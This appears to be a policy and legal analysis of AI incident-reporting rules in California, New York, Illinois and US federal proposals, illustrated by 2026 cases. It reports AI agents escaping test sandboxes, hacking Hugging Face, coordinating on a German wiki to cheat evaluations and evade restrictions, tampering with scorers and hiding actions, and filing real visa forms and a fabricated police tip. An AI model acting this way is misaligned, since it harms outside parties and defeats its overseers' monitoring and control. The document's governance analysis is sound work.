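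Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They do not have to produce a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries if it informs the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, it needs the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

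These summaries are the closest the three laws come to requiring confidential reports of evaluation results. They go further on internal deployment than the EU's rules, which leave it unclear whether a developer must report anything about an unreleased model. But the laws let the company decide almost entirely what a summary contains. A summary doesn't have to include scores, logs, samples of the model's output or separate results with safeguards on and off, all of which would help an official check the company's conclusion.

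The phrase "resulting from internal use" also excludes a good deal. A high score on the chemistry exam from Bowen and colleagues would be worrying mainly because a member of the public or a thief might obtain the model. A developer could reasonably decide that its own engineers' use of the model creates no such danger and leave the result out of the summary.

The summaries can also reach officials late, because no provision requires an urgent update for an alarming result. If a developer sends its summary on 31 March and the model breaks into the mock network on 2 April, officials may not receive the next summary until the end of June.

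The duty also covers "any" assessment, which doesn't by itself require a company to carry one out. The laws partly address this through the frontier AI framework, a published safety policy that each large developer must write and follow. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company that skipped an assessment promised in its framework would therefore break the law. The framework could still promise very little, which would leave little to summarise, although New York requires it to describe the company's approach "in detail".

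### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from misleading people about whether it is following its own framework. The law exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have copied both the rule and the exception.

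A company has to satisfy both halves of the exception. It fails if it honestly believed something no sensible engineer would believe, or if it made a plausible statement that it knew was false. The exception covers a statement that "was made" in good faith, so the relevant time should be when the company made it. Emails from that week would be better evidence than a lawyer's account from a year later.

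SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to report an incident. Suppose a developer decides that an edited score file does not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the attorney general later disagrees. The developer can argue that its judgement was right and no duty arose. If the event was a critical safety incident, good faith does not excuse the missing report, but the developer can argue that an honest mistake makes the violation less severe, which would reduce the penalty.

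A later explanation can itself break the rule, because it is a statement about how the company managed a risk. If a developer tells reporters that its safety team reviewed an event and found no danger, but no review took place, the attorney general could pursue the false explanation separately from the original silence. Leaving a bad result out of a transparency report might also make the rest of the report misleading. The rule would not apply to a company that says nothing.

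### Penalties and confidentiality

In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to a missing summary, a misleading statement or a breach of the company's own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

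These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, which is about the minimum for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. Frontier developers below that revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty sections of all three laws mention only large developers, so a smaller one would face no penalty under those sections for failing to report.

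Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, although New York's exemption for summaries cites the section on frameworks instead of the section that requires the summaries. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government. The public will see only anonymised totals in annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The exemptions keep sensitive details private, but they also prevent journalists from using a records request to find out whether a company reported an incident that has become public.

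### Employees and auditors

The state may therefore depend on someone inside the company to reveal a missing report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person at work about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's rules for developers. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. These protections don't cover disclosures to the press.

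For other staff in California, protection depends on what they report. According to Kodama and Chen, the state's general whistleblower law covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a statute. An engineer on a product team would therefore be protected if she reported an incident that the company unlawfully failed to disclose. If she learned of a frightening test result that no law required the company to disclose, she would have no violation to report, and the special protection for warnings about danger would not apply to her.

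Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and officers must receive the complaints at least once a quarter, except complaints that accuse them personally. This helps establish who in the company knew what, and when, if the company later claims ignorance.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The Illinois law has similar protections and internal channels but doesn't include this rule on proof. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on other laws.

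Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, says that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models and that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

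The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and explain the company's reasons for it. This could produce an independent record of those reasons within a year or so of the decision, which is later than a record made at the time but may well be earlier than any public discovery.

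The Act is less clear about whether an auditor must check for unreported incidents. The audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries, while incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor could still examine incident reporting indirectly, since each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Elsewhere, the Act appears to be written as if audits include incident reporting, so the legislature may have intended a broader review than the audit section provides for.

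### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public dispute under SB 53 concerned how a company interpreted its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said the model was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, a risk level in its framework, but that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

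Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

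OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report it cited, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

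The tests gave weak support for that conclusion. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that the model had high hacking ability, but it assumed the ability was there and applied safeguards against misuse. For autonomy, it instead concluded that the ability was absent and left out the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

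OpenAI published its reason alongside the model and before the complaint, so it was not a post-hoc justification in the usual sense. But OpenAI gave that reason after writing the framework, and it narrowed what the company seemed to have promised there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

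Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, even if it acted in good faith. If OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, the company's sincere belief that it didn't would be no defence. The good-faith exception could, however, protect a mistaken statement that the company had complied. An ambiguous framework helps the company in both cases, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

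OpenAI could also have changed the framework openly. SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change after the model has been released. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law set a low floor and mainly required companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

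California's attorney general made no public finding at the time. A representative told Nolan the office was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Pressure to widen the duties

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, its global affairs team said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told the magazine that the company might want to help prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

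In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a more detailed assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report supports the basic design of SB 53, in which companies write their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and government checks their claims. It calls the law a "critical first step" but says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

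SB 53's provisions for checking reports seem weaker than its duty to report. The law directs the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but doesn't expressly empower it to demand a company's logs or run its own tests. The EU's AI Office can do both. If a company files nothing, the California office has nothing to review unless an employee or a member of the public comes forward. The public can use the same reporting mechanism as companies, but the office may choose whether to review those reports.

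California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its task doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes most test results, though the legislature can still amend that definition.

New York's regulator has more freedom, because the RAISE Act authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident, and to recommend changes to the Act in its annual reports. Under this power, it could perhaps require more detail in the quarterly summaries, or a dated note whenever a company decides that an event is not a critical safety incident.

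All three states also let developers report under a federal rule instead, once the state has designated that rule as at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if that rule also required independent audits.

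## The United States federal government: from compulsory test reports to an instruction without a statute

The federal government once required developers to hand over the results of dangerous-capability evaluations whether or not anything had gone wrong, which California, New York and Illinois do not. President Joe Biden created the duty by executive order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump ended it in January 2025. In October 2026 Trump's administration told developers that they must disclose incidents, but Congress had not passed a law requiring this.

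### Test results under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure the state laws later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

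Companies had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what they had done about the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on a short list of subjects, including biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

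The developer in the mock-network example would have had to report the break-in, because exploiting software flaws was on the list. The duty applied even if nobody was hurt, and the company had little room to decide that the result was too minor to report. However, the order did not require companies to run the tests, so a developer that never tested its model against a network had no such result to report.

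InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ: Σχέδιο για την ασφάλεια των ισχυρών συστημάτων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (January 2024), a Greek news report, described developers as already obliged to share information with Commerce. The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no timetable. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. An alarming result could have been several months old by the time an official read it.

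The bureau had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, but it removed the instruction to use the Act for this purpose, and the proposal went no further. Because the duty came from a president's order, another president could end it without a vote in Congress.

No equally broad requirement replaced it. In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA reported that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply if the event is also, for example, a leak of personal data or a cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test, with no such consequence, may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

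### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap on 25 June 2026. His press release, printed in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes a duty to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering any of several things:

- a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
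- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own;
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

Although the bill is called the AI Incident Reporting Act, this list includes evaluation results. A developer whose model broke into a mock power grid could owe a report even if the model did what the testers asked. Resisting shutdown during a test would also qualify, even if it had no effect outside the company.

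Commerce would decide which models the duty covers. It would also set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains. Commerce would therefore control much of the materiality test that the state laws leave to developers, though developers would still advise on the thresholds. The duty could not fully work until Commerce had made these decisions.

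The seven-day deadline raises the same difficulty as California's fifteen-day deadline, because it depends on what counts as discovery. The developer could send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which weakens the excuse that it was still investigating. For the most serious matters, such as evidence that a model can improve itself, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours, but the developer would still have seven days to report.

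According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a company that fails to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. A report 30 days late could cost the company up to $60 million. The bill would also protect reports from public disclosure but let Commerce use them for enforcement.

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), the bill had one sponsor, was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and had no amendments by early July. CNA's September explainer still described federal reporting rules as proposals.

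One competitor to Moran's bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would combine incident reporting with model cards, risk frameworks and independent audits, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer. Obernolte's office says it would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. An earlier draft that the two members released in June would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised that draft's audits, which would have judged both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. But it reported that House Democrats would strongly oppose the bill and that Republican leaders were sceptical.

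After the Hugging Face break-in, Moran joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require companies to report incidents. An earlier bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, was proposed in 2024 to improve the tracking of AI incidents and security flaws. Rep. Deborah Ross's office says its sponsors have since included it in a package of more than 20 bills.

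### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed events that probably fell outside every reporting duty then in force in the United States. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The applications were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and it said the model had not compromised its systems. In a separate test, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

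| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May 2026 and 19 in August (the year is disputed) | 18 July 2026 |
| Anthropic found it | Late September | 28 September |
| Anthropic told the body affected | 8 October | 7 October |
| Anthropic published a report | 9 October | 9 October |

Accounts differ on when the 19 applications were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a conservative commentary site, dates them to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, after the single application in May. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing the New York Times, also places all 20 between May and August 2026. The later date looks more likely, and it would mean the State Department heard within about ten weeks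 rather than after more than a year.

Anthropic contacted the White House on 9 October, the day it published its report, and said that it had notified each agency involved. The report did not name the agencies or other outside bodies because, the company said, some of them had asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The public learned the names from the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

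Anthropic said the models had behaved this way because they were trying to finish their tasks. In one case it described, a model could not use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, identifies this as the State Department case. On the murder tip, PJ Media quotes the company as saying that the model appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task". The tip read as a witness statement, and the police might well have acted on it if their website's spam filter had not caught it.

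These are Anthropic's interpretations of its own test transcripts. An outside check may be possible, because in September, after a more serious group of incidents, Anthropic had agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff. Anthropic had found that those earlier incidents showed "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Filing a real form because the practice one was broken seems to be a milder example of this.

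Anthropic attributed the timing to the order of its search. Its review began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the models were not supposed to have internet access. It later extended the review to tests where it had deliberately allowed access, first looking for incidents as serious as the earlier ones. It looked for less serious cases only after finding none.

Part of this account has support from before the October disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, had already described a review of cybersecurity transcripts. The company had a sensible reason to start there, since a model that hacks a company is more urgent than one that files a blank form. But this explains only why the review took until late September to reach these cases, not why nobody noticed at the time that a model was sending forms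 to real websites.

It also does not cover the days after the discovery. Anthropic found the police tip 72 days after the model sent it and told the police nine days after that. The State Department waited at least eight days to be told. The company may have needed the time to identify the recipients and check the facts, but if Moran's bill had been law and had covered these events, the company would have missed its seven-day deadline.

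The bill probably would not have covered these incidents. Submitting a real form without permission is not obviously an attempt to evade oversight. The state definitions fit even less well, since nobody was injured and the false tip went to the police rather than the developer. Anthropic called the real-world impact "minimal", and the State Department's account supports this for the visa forms. The company still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably detected such behaviour.

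### The instruction from the White House

The White House took a harsher view. Its reply on 9 October came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced five days earlier, and described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other senior officials.

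The task force then told the whole industry that companies had to disclose incidents involving their models without delay and act quickly to repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report, the task force called this a critical national security obligation and warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. It also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the bodies affected, and make amends to them.

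The press accounts mention no statute behind the instruction. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump announced the task force without saying what authority it would have. The announcement followed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed on 29 September. The companies promise internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes it as voluntary, so it can't create a legal duty to report.

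Clayton's remarks suggest that the duty did not yet exist. On 17 October, eight days after the task force had said that disclosure was not optional, MeriTalk reported that he had cited the visa applications to show why the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. There would be less need to consider them if companies already had a binding obligation to report. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

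The administration can still pressure a developer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that officials had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When that failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might therefore report an incident without asking which law requires it. But export controls restrict who may have a model, and using them to punish a late report would probably lead to a court challenge.

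Scott Kupor, the task force's vice-chair, has said that it will rely on existing criminal and civil laws and work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, legal experts warn that this will be difficult because the laws on hacking and product liability were not written with AI models in mind. Most of these laws also punish the harm, or a lie about it, and barely cover silence. The FTC, for example, can pursue companies that deceive consumers about product safety, so it could perhaps act against a developer that claimed to disclose every incident and then hid one. A developer that had made no such claim would be harder to act against.

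The instruction also leaves most parts of a reporting duty undefined. It applies to "incidents", but news reports describe these differently. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) refers to "security incidents", while *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) refers to any instance of "rogue behavior". Under the first description, a company might leave out the visa forms, since no system was compromised. Under the second, it might have to report a model that edited its own score file and affected nobody. An evaluation result alone, such as a successful break-in on a mock network, seems to fall outside both.

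The instruction also sets no starting point for "immediately". The clock could start at the event, the first suspicion or the end of an investigation, and Anthropic could claim to have been prompt only if it started at the end of the investigation. Aydogan notes that there is no stated penalty. There is also no stated protection for a company that reports early, and the accounts don't mention any excuse that the government would accept for a late report.

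### Voluntary practices and an unfinished process

At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force put one of its leaders, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Kupor had told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* says he discussed having outside auditors report to company boards, with officials able to verify the results.

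On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The practices supply some of the definitions missing from the task force's statement. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

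An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition is therefore wider than the state laws' list, and it covers much misbehaviour during tests, such as editing a score file or trying to reach a forbidden machine. It still leaves out dangerous abilities that a model shows only when testers ask for them, such as breaking into the mock network as instructed.

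Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, since nobody had told the model to use the real website. The word "significant" leaves the most room for argument. A developer could say that 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed were too trivial to count. An official could reply that the model had ignored the boundary between a test and a real government service, and that the next form might be complete.

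The definition also excludes actions that an attacker has directed. If the model had applied for visas because a stranger had hidden instructions on a web page, the agencies would not treat this as a control incident, though it might be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot and complains that the practices are written for AI developers and do little for the outside bodies whose systems the agents reach. The executive estimates that four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and that roughly half reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem, but the complaint is fair, because the Philadelphia police could not have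 known that a model had written the tip until Anthropic told them.

On reporting, the agencies ask companies first to meet any existing legal duties, then to share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should, where appropriate, give the public details "as early as feasible". The guidance especially targets unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, so it covers the internal stage, where the EU's duties are unclear, but companies can decline to follow it.

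The practices would also make later explanations easier to check. Companies that follow them would preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. An investigator could then compare a company's account of a model's behaviour with the logged behaviour. The logs would be less useful for establishing why managers decided to wait before telling anyone, which would need a separate record.

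According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to revise its main guidance on responding to computer incidents, possibly adding a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It also plans to study how companies should share information about such incidents. As far as is publicly known, Michael had not published his reporting process by early December 2026.

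He will have to decide how the government may use what companies tell it because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could also help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Moran's bill would at least keep reports from the public. The task force has announced no comparable protection, so a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to report as little as it can.

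## OpenAI in 2026: three incidents, when each was disclosed and why

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, filled a German wiki with thousands of messages and got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In each case the models were working as agents on internal tests, and nobody had told them to do so. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after it worked out that its agents were responsible. It said nothing publicly about the wiki messages until outsiders exposed them, and it took about a month to tell Australia about the portal access.

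| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From mid-May, for about two months | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI's discovery | 19–20 July | Date not public; weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | By 12 August |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | No public date | 10 September |
| Notice to government | No public date | The European Commission had a report by 7 September | 10 September, in the same email |
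| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September by Reuters and the researchers, 5 September by OpenAI | 24 September by the Australian prime minister |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and set up the tests without internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and went to Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, to look for answers to their tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

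Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel some login details. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

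There were signs of trouble before 20 July, the date from which OpenAI's disclosure looks prompt. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline and, the next day, told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

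Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some of them, "with the benefit of hindsight", could have triggered an earlier response. It added that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board at the time. But one of its teams had seen the board in May, so a rule that counts what staff knew would date the company's knowledge earlier than one that counts only what managers knew.

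The main public account of the warnings in May and June is OpenAI's own, and outsiders have not checked it. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on the company's tests and get round its restrictions. Counts range from more than 15,000 edits to about 18,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000, based on a report by researchers led by the Nightingale Collective.

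According to Fortune (2026), these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so they did not need to break out of anything. On 9 September the magazine reported that the researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites.

Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, reports that two of the researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the open web for unauthorised agent activity. No monitoring system had flagged it, and nobody had tipped them off.

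The messages are in the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's conduct afterwards is harder to establish. Reuters reported that its leadership had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, adds that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to say nothing.

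OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and a spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. These denials don't cover executives who aren't lawyers, and neither they nor OpenAI's public statement gave a date for when the leadership found out. But OpenAI did write in the statement that "we considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment", meaning that a model acted against its developer's intentions. The past tense suggests somebody at OpenAI had assessed the incident before Reuters exposed it.

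Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If Reuters has the dates right, OpenAI may have known about the wiki at the time, and refusing to answer a direct question is harder to defend than not volunteering the information.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending as part of an internal test. The Medicare statistics portal blocked the agent from some information, but the agent found a way in and read non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

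Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the most detailed timeline, which comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests that followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

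Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

The government was responsible for some of the later delay. The news reached the prime minister's office eight days after the agency read the email. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, because ministerial staff feared the company would announce the breach first. A regulator that is also the victim may have its own reasons for wanting less publicity.

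### Whether California's law required a report

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident to the Hugging Face incident. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception of the developer, applies only if all its conditions hold at once.

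The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might equally have used every means available without trying to hide anything, and the facts public in July did not show which was true. Later evidence favours deception. Redwood Research found that agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that an agent tried to hide its actions. OpenAI could still argue that the agents got past its controls by exploiting technical flaws rather than by deceiving it.

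The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They thought the last condition, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to satisfy. They argued that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety policy it publishes to comply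 with California's law, also gives the autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws as an example of its highest cyber risk tier. The agents did that at least once. The tier requires much more, such as doing it across many well-defended critical systems, so it remains doubtful that the condition was met, though less so than in July.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it. Reports are supposed to produce that information, but under the law's definition a company has no duty to report until it already has the information.

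If the break-in qualified, OpenAI's report to California was due by 4 August, counting from 20 July. The public does not know whether OpenAI filed one, and the state keeps such reports confidential.

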